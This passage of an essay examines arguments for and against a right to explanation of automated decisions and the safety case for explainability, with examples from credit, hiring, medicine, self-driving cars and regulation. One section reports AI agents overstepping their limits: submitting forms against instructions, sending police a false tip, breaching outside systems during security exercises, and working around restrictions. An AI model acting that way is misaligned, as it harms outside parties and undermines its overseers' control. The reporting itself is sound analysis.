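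Vredenburgh thinks the burden of providing explanations is tolerable, partly because employment law, credit law and administrative law already require reasons in many situations. She also thinks explanations take fewer resources to produce for software than for people. One technique produces a post-hoc explanation by extracting rules from a simple model that imitates the complex one. The deployer can keep using the complex model to make decisions.

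This is the weakest part of Vredenburgh's argument. Where the two models disagree, the applicant gets an explanation that doesn't match the actual decision. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* warns that such approximations may be too unreliable to help anyone overturn an unfair decision, and may create misplaced trust. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate rules, and she makes her requirements depend on the stakes. If a high-stakes system imposes harms or distributes entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations, as long as competitors are equally well placed to use them. She treats credit in the United States as an entitlement and a single job application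 as a smaller matter, so even on her view the rejected job applicant has a weaker claim than the refused borrower.

### When the criteria emerge along the way

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation. They argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone independent can check it. These two requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria and cannot fix them in advance.

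Suppose a company is hiring a van driver and also its first head of product for a new market. The criteria for the driver are easy to set in advance: the right licence, two years without an accident, and availability at weekends. If the company rejects an applicant because he lacks the licence, it can give him that reason, which is true and which he can check. The company has lost nothing by using criteria set in advance.

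The advertisement for a head of product asks for eight years' experience and an engineering degree. At the interviews, the third candidate asks who will look after customers once the product is on sale. The panel realises that it has been neglecting what is most likely to make the product fail, and it starts to judge every candidate on it. It hires her over Daniel, who has more experience and a better degree, and Daniel asks why.

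The panel could invent a shortfall in Daniel's experience, but he could check that and find it false. It could say truthfully that she showed better judgement about something the panel came to value during the interviews, but Daniel couldn't check that, and the panel could say the same if it had simply disliked him. If the panel had instead settled the criteria and their weights before the interviews and stuck to them, every rejected applicant would have had a true explanation they could check, but the company would have hired Daniel, the worse choice.

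Cordasco and Véliz see a similar structure in AI systems. If the company trained a model on the careers of past employees, the model might find that some combination of forty details in an application predicts success. The company could offer a short list of factors that misdescribes the model, give a faithful account that no applicant could verify, or restrict the model to criteria named in advance and accept worse predictions. Worse predictions would also harm other people, including the candidate who should have got the job, and those people might reasonably reject a rule that required worse predictions.

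Cordasco and Véliz conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself ground a general right to such demanding, or "thick", explanations, because a duty to give them would systematically lower the quality of decisions. They allow that legality, fairness and trust can justify thick explanations in narrower circumstances. Daniel would have a better claim, for example, if he had evidence that the panel marked him down for his age, or if the company had promised to judge everyone by the advertisement.

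Their objection is strong for jobs like head of product but weak for welfare benefits. Legislation sets who qualifies for a benefit, so a system that discovered its own criteria would be applying the wrong law. Credit is somewhere in between, because a lender knows it is trying to predict repayment but has to discover what predicts it. The accuracy it would lose by using only factors that applicants can check has to be measured, and may differ between lenders. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* adds that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to final outcomes, which also depend on the people who oversee it. For many current systems, problems with oversight and accountability can make the overall results worse even when the model is more accurate than what it replaced.

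### Trust and autonomy

If self-advocacy supports a right to an explanation only for some decisions, other grounds may cover some of the rest. Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from informed consent. People who give a company their data cannot know how it will later use the data, because machine learning produces uses that nobody foresaw. Their consent is therefore incomplete unless the company gives them some assurance that they can trust it. Kim and Routledge argue that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards provides this assurance in a way that nothing else does, so a right to such explanations helps complete their consent.

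Kim and Routledge use the example of the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched with Goldman Sachs in 2019. David and Jamie Hansson filed joint tax returns and Jamie had the higher credit score, but David's credit limit was twenty times hers. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs then said that it did not make decisions based on gender. This did not explain her limit, since a model can discriminate by gender without using it as an input. Kim and Routledge propose giving people in her position a "remedial" explanation, which they could use to seek redress. They also propose "updating" explanations, which let people decide whether to keep sharing their data.

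The claim that nothing else could provide the assurance is hard to accept, since an independent audit or a long record of good conduct might also give people grounds for trust. The argument also gives little support to a right to explanation for benefits claimants, who have not consented in any meaningful sense. Its advantage is that it covers targeted advertising, where a company may profile people without refusing them anything. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* applies the same reasoning to British lending and reports new survey evidence that people want explanations when lenders turn them down.

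Appeals to autonomy are common but often vague. Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, complain that researchers have paid much less attention to why anyone should have a right to explanation than to what explanations are. The simplest version of the argument is that people run their own lives better if they understand the decisions that affect them. This can be true even when they could not have changed the result. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, describes someone whose health insurer refuses a request because of a pre-existing condition. She can't get rid of the condition, but once she knows the reason she can look for another insurer or vote for a different health system. Using an explanation this way goes a little beyond self-advocacy, because she is not trying to satisfy the insurer's rules or correct a mistake.

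### Whether software has reasons to give

Taylor grants that explanations would be valuable but doubts that automated systems can supply the ones people want. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage and tells her it was because she lacks a long loan history. She may reasonably ask why that should matter. A long history might show that someone uses credit responsibly, or it might merely correlate with being well off, in which case the rule is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality. To tell which, she needs the reason the factor counts. But it is not clear that software has reasons, and Taylor compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained on her.

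She also worries that it may be impossible to find out which factors made the difference in a complex model's decision, and that a right to this much information would expose companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. She thinks such a right would need a very strong argument. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to object to it, however it reaches its decisions.

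The comparison with the cloud is less damaging than it looks, because a bank chose to use the model and can be asked why it lets loan history count. Taylor replies that companies usually hide their reasons too, but a right to explanation could remove that secrecy. If the bank has no answer because it never asked why the variable works, the applicant has learned something important about the bank. Taylor's worry about complex models is more serious, and its force depends on how well engineers can probe a given system.

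Judging by outcomes is also better at protecting groups than individuals. An audit might show that a lender refuses too many women, but a woman who was refused would not learn from it whether her file contains a mistake or what she should do before applying again. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve people's autonomy.

Edwards and Veale (2018) worry in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that a right to explanation leaves it to users to find and challenge bad decisions. Few people have ever used even their existing right to ask organisations for the data held about them. An explanation may not reveal that a system is biased, since bias often appears only across many cases. The explanation may also come too late. Investigations of the software that US courts use to predict reoffending found discrimination that had been going on for years.

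Vredenburgh's free experts would meet much of this concern, if someone paid for them. Without them, the right would mainly benefit people like Behm, whose father knew what to do. Edwards and Veale call the right a possible "good place to start" but object to relying on it alone. *No right to an explanation* goes further, arguing that in most cases the right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its supporters want. It also argues that they have no good grounds for demanding more justification of automated decisions than of comparable policies based on social or natural science.

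### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues, whose work is discussed in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022), argue that human decisions depend heavily on hunches and personal impressions, and that people often invent reasons afterwards without realising it. A loan officer may sincerely say she refused an applicant because of his debts when she was reacting to his unshaven face. They argue that if we accept such explanations from people, we should not require software to show how it works internally.

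Supporters of this argument often cite experiments on "choice blindness". In one, Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive. By sleight of hand, the experimenter then handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and gave sincere reasons for a choice they had not made.

Peters replies that this overlooks what people do next. When participants in a follow-up study had to choose again, they tended to pick the face they had given reasons for, not the one they originally preferred. In another study, people mistakenly defended a political view opposite to their own, and the change in their attitudes lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons. Peters concludes that giving a reason is partly a commitment to act on it. A recruiter who says she rejected someone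 for lack of experience can expect criticism if she then hires somebody equally inexperienced. This pressure tends to make her stated reason true of her later decisions, even if it was false of the first.

An ordinary post-hoc explanation of a model does not influence the model's later decisions. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while a separate program explains its predictions by age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the data. The explanation is wrong and will stay wrong until a programmer notices, since the explaining program cannot influence the predicting one. A human official who cited age would have some reason to start relying on it.

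Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and his evidence roughly supports that. He also points out that people rarely accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons. This is weak evidence about institutions, because a rejected applicant hardly ever sees how the recruiter treated everyone else. The recruiter's commitment to follow her stated reason also helps future applicants more than the present one. If the reason was false when she gave it, the person she rejected still has a false explanation, even if she follows it faithfully from then on. The reply is therefore useful to people who want to adapt to decisions, but of little use to people who want to contest them.

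Peters's obstacle, a separate explaining program with no influence on the decision, is partly absent when a language model makes a decision and writes its own explanation. What the model has written becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so a reason it states for rejecting one applicant can affect its decision about a later applicant in the same session. The model can also write its reasons before it decides. Those reasons may help to produce the decision, but whether they do needs testing.

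The reasons a model states normally have no influence on its decisions in later sessions. When a company processes each application separately, the model cannot see the reasons it gave for earlier ones, and giving them does not change its parameters. It also has no colleague who remembers what it said last week. Developers can choose to train models to be more consistent, but an applicant can't take that consistency for granted, as she might with a professional who has a reputation to lose. A deployer could partly make up for this by storing every decision with its stated reason, showing the model earlier decisions in similar cases, and having a person investigate conflicts. The applicant could then hold the deployer to the reasons its model gave.

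## Whether safety requires knowing why a system acts

Even a deployer that owes nobody an explanation has to avoid injuring people. The safety argument for explainability is that when a system's reasons are hidden, its hazards are hidden too. Knowing the reasons can expose a right answer reached for a wrong reason, which becomes a wrong answer when conditions change. It can also show where the system is likely to do something unexpected and, after an accident, help investigators find and fix the cause. Opponents reply that good testing protects people better than explanations do, and that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody fully understands.

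### The model that treated asthma as a good sign

In the mid-1990s a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor.)

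The project also tried a less accurate method that produced rules people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below the average. Without that care, their risk was much higher. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

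An ordinary accuracy test would miss this. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model trained on hospital records predicts 5%. The researchers then check it against patients they had set aside, who also got intensive care, and 5% of them died. The prediction looks perfect, but if the hospital acts on it by sending asthma patients home, 20% of them die.

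Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 9,847 of these pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. It scored best of the five models they compared, and it had learned the same asthma rule. Because the rule was accurate for the test patients, deleting it would probably have lowered the score or left it unchanged.

Nobody saw the rule that asthma lowers risk inside the original neural networks. The researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it because the pattern was in the data and a cruder method had found it. They knew ways to fix that one problem, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, which could have made them look low-risk in the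 data. The project chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a researcher could correct that mistake by changing one number.

Reading the rule helped only because the readers knew enough about asthma to find it absurd. An equally dangerous rule that sounded sensible might have survived. The newer model also treats chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care also explains these patterns, but they would need to investigate before removing either factor.

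### Where a system will behave unexpectedly

The pneumonia data contained plenty of asthma patients, but other hazards come from cases that the data hardly covers. In the same records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital started recording everyone's heart rate, the model would receive thousands of ordinary values that were absent from its training data. The test score would not reveal this problem, because the test patients' records have the same gap. Caruana and colleagues noticed the gap because the model's graph for heart rate looked odd.

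*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites a similar surprise on the road, when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. The mistake is easy to understand afterwards, given the moon's shape and colour, but to predict it, engineers would have had to know how much the software relied on those features to identify traffic lights. Without that knowledge, Buijsman notes, developers generally discover such mistakes only through extensive testing.

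Testing is harder still for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and can end up in almost any situation. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot test a model in every environment it might encounter, so it relies on a limited set of tests and on observing real use. Tests and real use can give different results. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a task. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use.

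Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but describing what the evaluation was meant to measure moved the score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. To interpret the score, a tester therefore needs some idea of how the model interpreted the task. In these tests the models' mistake made them look worse than they were, but another model's mistake could just as easily make it look better than it is. The scores were still useful for comparing models, since OpenAI reports that models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

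### What investigators need after an accident

On 18 March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving into the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but the engineers had built in a one-second delay to stop the car from braking at false alarms.

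Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and removed the delay. Without details of the software's faults, someone might have guessed that the car failed to detect a person in the dark and fitted better sensors, which would have left those faults in place.

The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. The Board also criticised Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators. The investigators therefore had to establish more than why the software behaved as it did.

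To establish that part, they needed a moment-by-moment record of what the software had registered and planned, and access to engineers who knew which rules they had written. They didn't need to trace the calculations behind each label. Winfield argues in his Robohub article that operating an autonomous system without such a recorder should be illegal. A recorder is less informative when a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, because there may be no intermediate label or plan to record.

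An agent built on a language model leaves a different kind of record, a transcript of its actions and written reasoning. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done. In one of several cases involving online forms, recounted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to work through examples on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms, and the transcript suggested that it was inventing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

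In another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

These cases seem to call for different remedies, though an investigator who saw only the forms might treat them as one fault. A clear ban on submitting forms might have prevented the false tip, but the model that expected another page had already been told to stop. The model with the missing practice copy needed a more reliable test set-up. A deliberate attempt to mislead the police would have been far more serious than any of these. This assumes that the transcripts show what produced the actions, which needs separate testing. Anthropic says its interpretation may change with further analysis.

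A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them. Much depended on whether a model recognised that its target was a real system unrelated to the exercise. In one case, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. It also tried to abandon the task eight times. Anthropic was less concerned about this case than about the other three, but still found the model's disregard for possible victims worrying.

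Some of Anthropic's remedies would have worked whatever the models' reasons were. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, built tools to detect and block similar behaviour automatically. But a company cannot cut off internet access for an agent whose job requires it, so Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models. To do that, it needs to know which tendency to train against. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Investigators cannot always explain even this much. In October 2026, OpenAI said that it had no satisfying explanation for some of its own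 agents' misconduct.

### The case from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine should not put explanation ahead of accuracy. He uses aspirin and lithium, as Babic and colleagues use paracetamol, to argue that doctors can have good grounds for using a drug without knowing how it works.

London also argues that a convincing explanation can be a worse guide than careful measurement, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. In the 1980s, for example, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. The reasoning was easy to follow, since irregular beats were associated with sudden death and the drugs reduced them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients taking two of the drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. London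 concludes that when causes are this poorly understood, choosing a less accurate diagnostic tool because doctors can understand it will leave some patients' diseases undetected and send others for unnecessary tests.

This argument has support from a large Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. The women benefited without anyone having to explain why the software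 gave a particular scan a high score. The trial does not show that the software could safely work alone, because radiologists still read the scans.

London's supporters can also use the trial to answer the asthma example. An accuracy test on old records measures how well a model predicts what happens under existing treatment. The Swedish researchers measured what happened when clinics used the software, which is what matters for safety. The pneumonia researchers had also planned a clinical trial, which might have revealed the asthma problem.

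This is a good answer, but a trial would have had to let patients with asthma die to reveal the problem, and even then it might not have revealed it. Hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems, so sending low-risk patients home can save lives. If asthma patients were a small minority, the average outcome could have improved while theirs got much worse. Researchers would have noticed only if they had looked at asthma patients separately, and they had a reason to do that because they could read the rule.

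Some of London's allies accept that accuracy figures alone are not enough. Durán and Jongsma, whose view Buijsman discusses, think doctors may trust an opaque system if it is reliable, but they count expert knowledge as part of reliability. On their view, a program that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would be unreliable even if it scored well, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. This test is easy to apply when the only input is a face, but with 46 facts about each pneumonia patient, an expert would first have to find out how the model used them.

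### Where trials, trust and shared interests are missing

Lazar accepts that a patient may reasonably prefer a more effective treatment even if its workings are a mystery. He thinks this is because researchers can verify the results, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. In his view, these conditions are often missing when organisations use AI to exercise power.

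Lazar gives bail as an example of a result nobody can verify. Suppose a program predicts that a defendant will be arrested again if released, and the judge detains him. Nobody can then find out what the defendant would have done. Lazar says a randomised trial is inconceivable here, which is too strong. A court could randomly choose which cases come with a prediction, then compare the total numbers of detentions and new arrests with and without predictions. That would show whether the program improved results overall, but not whether it was right about any particular person the judge detained.

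Trust and shared interests matter to safety because somebody has to choose the tests and report the results. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that a claim about a model's safety is only as sound as the test behind it, and that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. A hospital that rigged a trial would harm the patients it wants to cure. A company selling software to a welfare agency might benefit from an easy test, and the claimants who would suffer from the errors are not its customers. An independent tester could solve much of this problem without explaining the model, so Lazar's reply supports outside testing as much as explainability.

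### When a more accurate model gives worse results

Buijsman argues that problems with human oversight can cancel out a model's accuracy. This argument challenges London's side on its own terms, because it appeals only to outcomes. He cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of software. Recruiters whose software was 85% accurate did worse than those whose software was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests the better software made them stop paying attention.

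People can also reject advice that is usually right. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to spot fake hotel reviews and showed them answers from a program that was 86% accurate. When the program disagreed with them, participants kept their own answer 72% of the time. They scored 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% scored by people who had no help.

Buijsman thinks good explanations would help with both problems because they make an answer easier to check. In an experiment by Spatola, people who received only a chatbot's answers relied on it more than people who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it just as much after its accuracy dropped. But Buijsman acknowledges that the common methods of explaining a model's output have made little or no difference to people's decisions. His evidence that deployers should test people and software together is stronger than his evidence that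 they need explanations. He also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these problems, his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. The Swedish trial tested radiologists and software together, so breast screening seems to be such a case.

A fully autonomous system has no human reviewers, so the problem of inattentive reviewers does not arise, but Buijsman's argument about learning from mistakes still applies. A deployer who knows why a decision went wrong has a better chance of preventing the next mistake. He admits that this may be partly wishful thinking for neural networks, which developers can mostly change only by retraining them, with side effects that are hard to predict. The repair in Tempe was more straightforward because the discarded history and the one-second delay were design choices that engineers could reverse.

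### The hazards that testing covers

Testing works best on harms that are frequent and easy to measure, and that arise in conditions similar to those of the test. In trials by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a security exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, 43 runs were almost certain to reveal this behaviour, but three runs would have had about an even chance of missing it.

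Rare harms take far more runs to detect. If a system does something dangerous once in every 100,000 decisions, testers need about 300,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that makes millions of small decisions a day can collect that many, if it can detect the failures and each one does little damage. For a car or an agent with access to important systems, even one failure may be unacceptable. And 300,000 runs without a failure are still weak evidence if real use differs from the test, as it would have for the asthma patients once hospitals stopped admitting them.

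Reasons are most needed when using the system changes the conditions that made it accurate, when nobody can measure the result, or when the harm is too rare or too serious to wait for. They are also needed after an accident, because engineers cannot learn from a failure rate what to repair. The reasons need not be complete. The pneumonia researchers needed to see which facts raised or lowered the predicted risk, and the Tempe investigators needed a log and the engineers' design rules. If even this is unavailable, a deployer may still be able to limit what the system can do, for example by keeping people out of the area where a robot works.

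## How strong the presumption should be and what it would demand

The arguments from legitimacy and safety leave open how much an organisation should give up for explainability. A regulator who accepts both arguments could forbid opaque systems altogether, treat opacity as one drawback to weigh against a system's benefits, or presume against opaque systems and make deployers justify an exception.

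### Between an absolute rule and one consideration among others

Neither argument supports requiring explanations in every case. Lazar accepts that a good enough end can excuse power that people cannot check, if no less objectionable means would achieve it. He also treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so an agency that explains most of its decisions is more legitimate than one that explains none. The safety argument is about preventing harm, so it no longer favours explainability where an opaque system has been shown to cause less harm than an explainable one.

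Perhaps a deployer should simply weigh explainability against other considerations. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) propose something like this in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*. A deployer would first work out who needs an explanation, how much harm the system could do and what the law requires. It would then see which technical tools are available, and finally choose a level of explanation after considering the costs, which the paper divides into seven kinds. On this view, explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits exceed their total costs.

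This would be sensible if someone could measure both sides. A deployer can easily price engineers and data storage, but the main benefit of an explanation is often the discovery of a mistake that nobody knew about. Before anyone read the rule about asthma, someone weighing the costs and benefits of the pneumonia models would have counted the neural network's higher score in its favour and missed the danger to asthma patients. Some of the mistakes in an opaque system stay hidden, so simple weighing tends to favour such systems. Lazar makes the related point that people who do not know how a system reaches its decisions must assume a substantial probability that it does so unreliably. A long record of good results could lower that probability, but someone would have to produce it.

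The deployer is usually the right party to produce it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that US law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from badly designed products even if the victim cannot show how the design decision was made, because manufacturers have the resources and expertise to test what they sell. Claimants and borrowers are no better able to test a model than car buyers are to test brakes. Incentives are another reason to place the burden on the deployer. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a prisoner who may serve extra years because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that built the score loses nothing.

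These reasons support a presumption in favour of explainability, not just giving it more weight. They are strongest when a system governs people, because Lazar already requires those in power to show that they had no less objectionable means available.

### What the burden of proof changes

Suppose a lender tests an opaque model and a readable scorecard on the same 1,700 past loans. (All the figures are invented.) On 94 loans the opaque model is right and the scorecard wrong, and on 77 the reverse is true. The opaque model gets 17 more loans right, an advantage of 1 percentage point. With a sample of this size, though, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from the opaque model being 0.5 points worse to 2.5 points better.

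Someone who simply weighs the pros and cons would take 1 point as the best estimate of the opaque model's advantage in accuracy. If she thinks explanations are worth half a point of accuracy, she will choose the opaque model. A presumption that requires a proven advantage would favour the scorecard, because the scorecard might in fact be more accurate.

If critics of the opaque model bore the burden of proof, they would have to show that the scorecard is at least as accurate. They would fail too, because the opaque model might really be 2.5 points better. On the same evidence, then, whichever side bears the burden of proof loses.

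The standard of proof also matters. If there was no reason beforehand to expect either model to be more accurate, these results imply about a 90% chance that the opaque one is. That would satisfy a regulator who only wanted to know which was more likely, but not one who wanted the whole interval above zero. If the advantage stayed at 1 point, the lender could meet the stricter standard by expanding the test to about 3,900 loans. But if the regulator demanded proof of an advantage greater than 1 point, and the true advantage was exactly 1 point, more testing would be very unlikely to help.

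A presumption lets outsiders check the decision to approve an opaque model against a standard that someone other than the deployer set in advance. A careful weighing of harms and benefits could have the same effect if it treated wrongful approval as a very serious harm, but the deployer usually does the weighing and can adjust the weights until it gets the answer it wants.

### Six settings and four grades

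The strength of a presumption depends on six settings: which decisions trigger it, who bears the burden of proof, how much proof they need, which grounds for an exception count, which duties a deployer with an exception still has, and what happens to a deployer that fails. The table shows how these settings might combine into four grades of strength.

| Setting | Disclosure by default | Explain or say why not | Strong presumption | Outright ban |
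|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that trigger it | All automated decisions about people | Decisions with more than a trivial effect on someone | Decisions that govern people, control access to important goods or could cause grave harm | A fixed list of decisions |
| Burden of proof | On anyone who wants more than basic disclosure | On the deployer to give a reason, then on critics to rebut it | On the deployer throughout | On the deployer, to show that its system is explainable |
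| Standard of proof | None for the deployer | A plausible reason | Clear evidence that outsiders can check | No evidence can justify an opaque system |
| Grounds for exception | Almost any, including trade secrecy | Any relevant ground, including cost | A short list fixed in advance | None |
| Duties that remain | To say that the system is in use | To publish the reason and offer a review | To keep records, test, monitor, hear appeals and reapply | None, since nobody may use the system |
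| Consequence of failure | An order to disclose | An order to reconsider | No deployment, and a fresh look at past decisions | Withdrawal of the system |

The settings can also vary independently, so many real proposals fall between two grades. For example, a rule that covered every decision and put the whole burden on deployers would still be weak if the only penalty was a small fine.

### Waiting for a complaint

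Under the two milder grades, the burden falls mostly on people who suspect that something is wrong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society generally expects people to explain a decision when it affects someone else, it would be useful to know whether it was a mistake (for instance, because the victim could get compensation), and there is some reason to suspect a mistake, such as an irrelevant input, a baffling result or a decision-maker with something to gain. These conditions are matters of degree, so people may demand an explanation for a serious injury on fairly weak evidence of error.

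Doshi-Velez and colleagues would, for now, hold AI to the same standard of explanation as people. If the law would require a person to explain a decision, a deployer that uses software to make it must be able to explain it too. This would stop organisations from using software to escape scrutiny, without requiring companies to build explanations into products such as toasters.

The condition about suspecting a mistake is hard to meet when the system is opaque. The graduate whose letter cited her income had no reason to suspect that her college had counted against her. Doshi-Velez and colleagues offer a partial answer. Company directors may be tempted to enrich themselves at their shareholders' expense, they note, so society may want boards to explain their decisions publicly and in advance, even when nothing looks wrong. An insurer that saves money whenever its software refuses a claim faces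 a similar temptation. By this reasoning, many deployers should have to explain themselves before anyone complains.

Records also have to be kept before anyone complains. A doctor can usually reconstruct her reasons months later, but software retains only what its engineers designed it to retain. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that courts can already draw conclusions against a party that lacks evidence it should have had, or hold that party liable for unreasonable record-keeping. With stricter record-keeping duties, their proposal comes close to "explain or say why not".

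British politicians have made several mild proposals. *Government must help citizens challenge algorithm decisions, MPs conclude* (Trendall, 2018) reports that in May 2018 a House of Commons committee urged government departments to say publicly where and how they use algorithms. That is disclosure by default, though the committee also wanted the government to consider an enforceable right to explanation. A later parliamentary report, *Governance of AI*, lists "appropriate transparency and explainability" among the five principles behind the government's approach. The word "appropriate" leaves all six settings open. In a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister would not confirm when the government might introduce an AI bill.

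Abiri (2026) gives a more definite list of substitutes for explaining individual decisions, including published principles and a predictable review. On the scale above, this position is "explain or say why not", with demanding duties that remain when a decision is not explained.

### Preferring models that people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist, considers a stronger rule for certain high-stakes decisions. Under it, nobody could deploy a black box (a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret) if an interpretable model performed equally well. Organisations would be responsible for checking that no such model existed.

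Her main example is COMPAS, the secret program that scores defendants in US courts. An algorithm called CORELS produced a rival model with only three rules. The model predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A long list of factors also gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of the entries at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

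Rudin also doubts that a small advantage in a one-off test means much. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and trying again. A lender that chose an opaque model to gain 1 point might therefore miss a bigger improvement.

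Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured records, such as criminal histories or loan files. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and would rule out black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless they are "absolutely necessary", which it doubts they ever are. That doubt is hard to accept for language tasks, because no interpretable model can do what a large language model does. Rudin's rule might therefore not restrict an agency that used a language model to decide appeals, since the agency would have no equally good interpretable model to use instead. A strong presumption would still require the agency to show sufficient grounds for using the model, and would impose continuing duties if it succeeded.

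Rudin recognises that a rule like hers, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from developing useful tools. She therefore suggests a weaker alternative, requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. This would at least force organisations to try those methods. It fits the "explain or say why not" approach, and it would be a reasonable minimum even for decisions that do not justify a strong presumption.

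### Proposals to ban opaque systems

A House of Lords committee took a stricter view in *AI in the UK* (2018). The committee considered it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Where neural networks could not yet do this, deployers might have to wait. The committee gave no grounds for exception, so this is a ban on any such system until it can adequately explain its decisions. If "full" means complete, the ban would cover almost every complex system, including software that helps radiologists find cancers.

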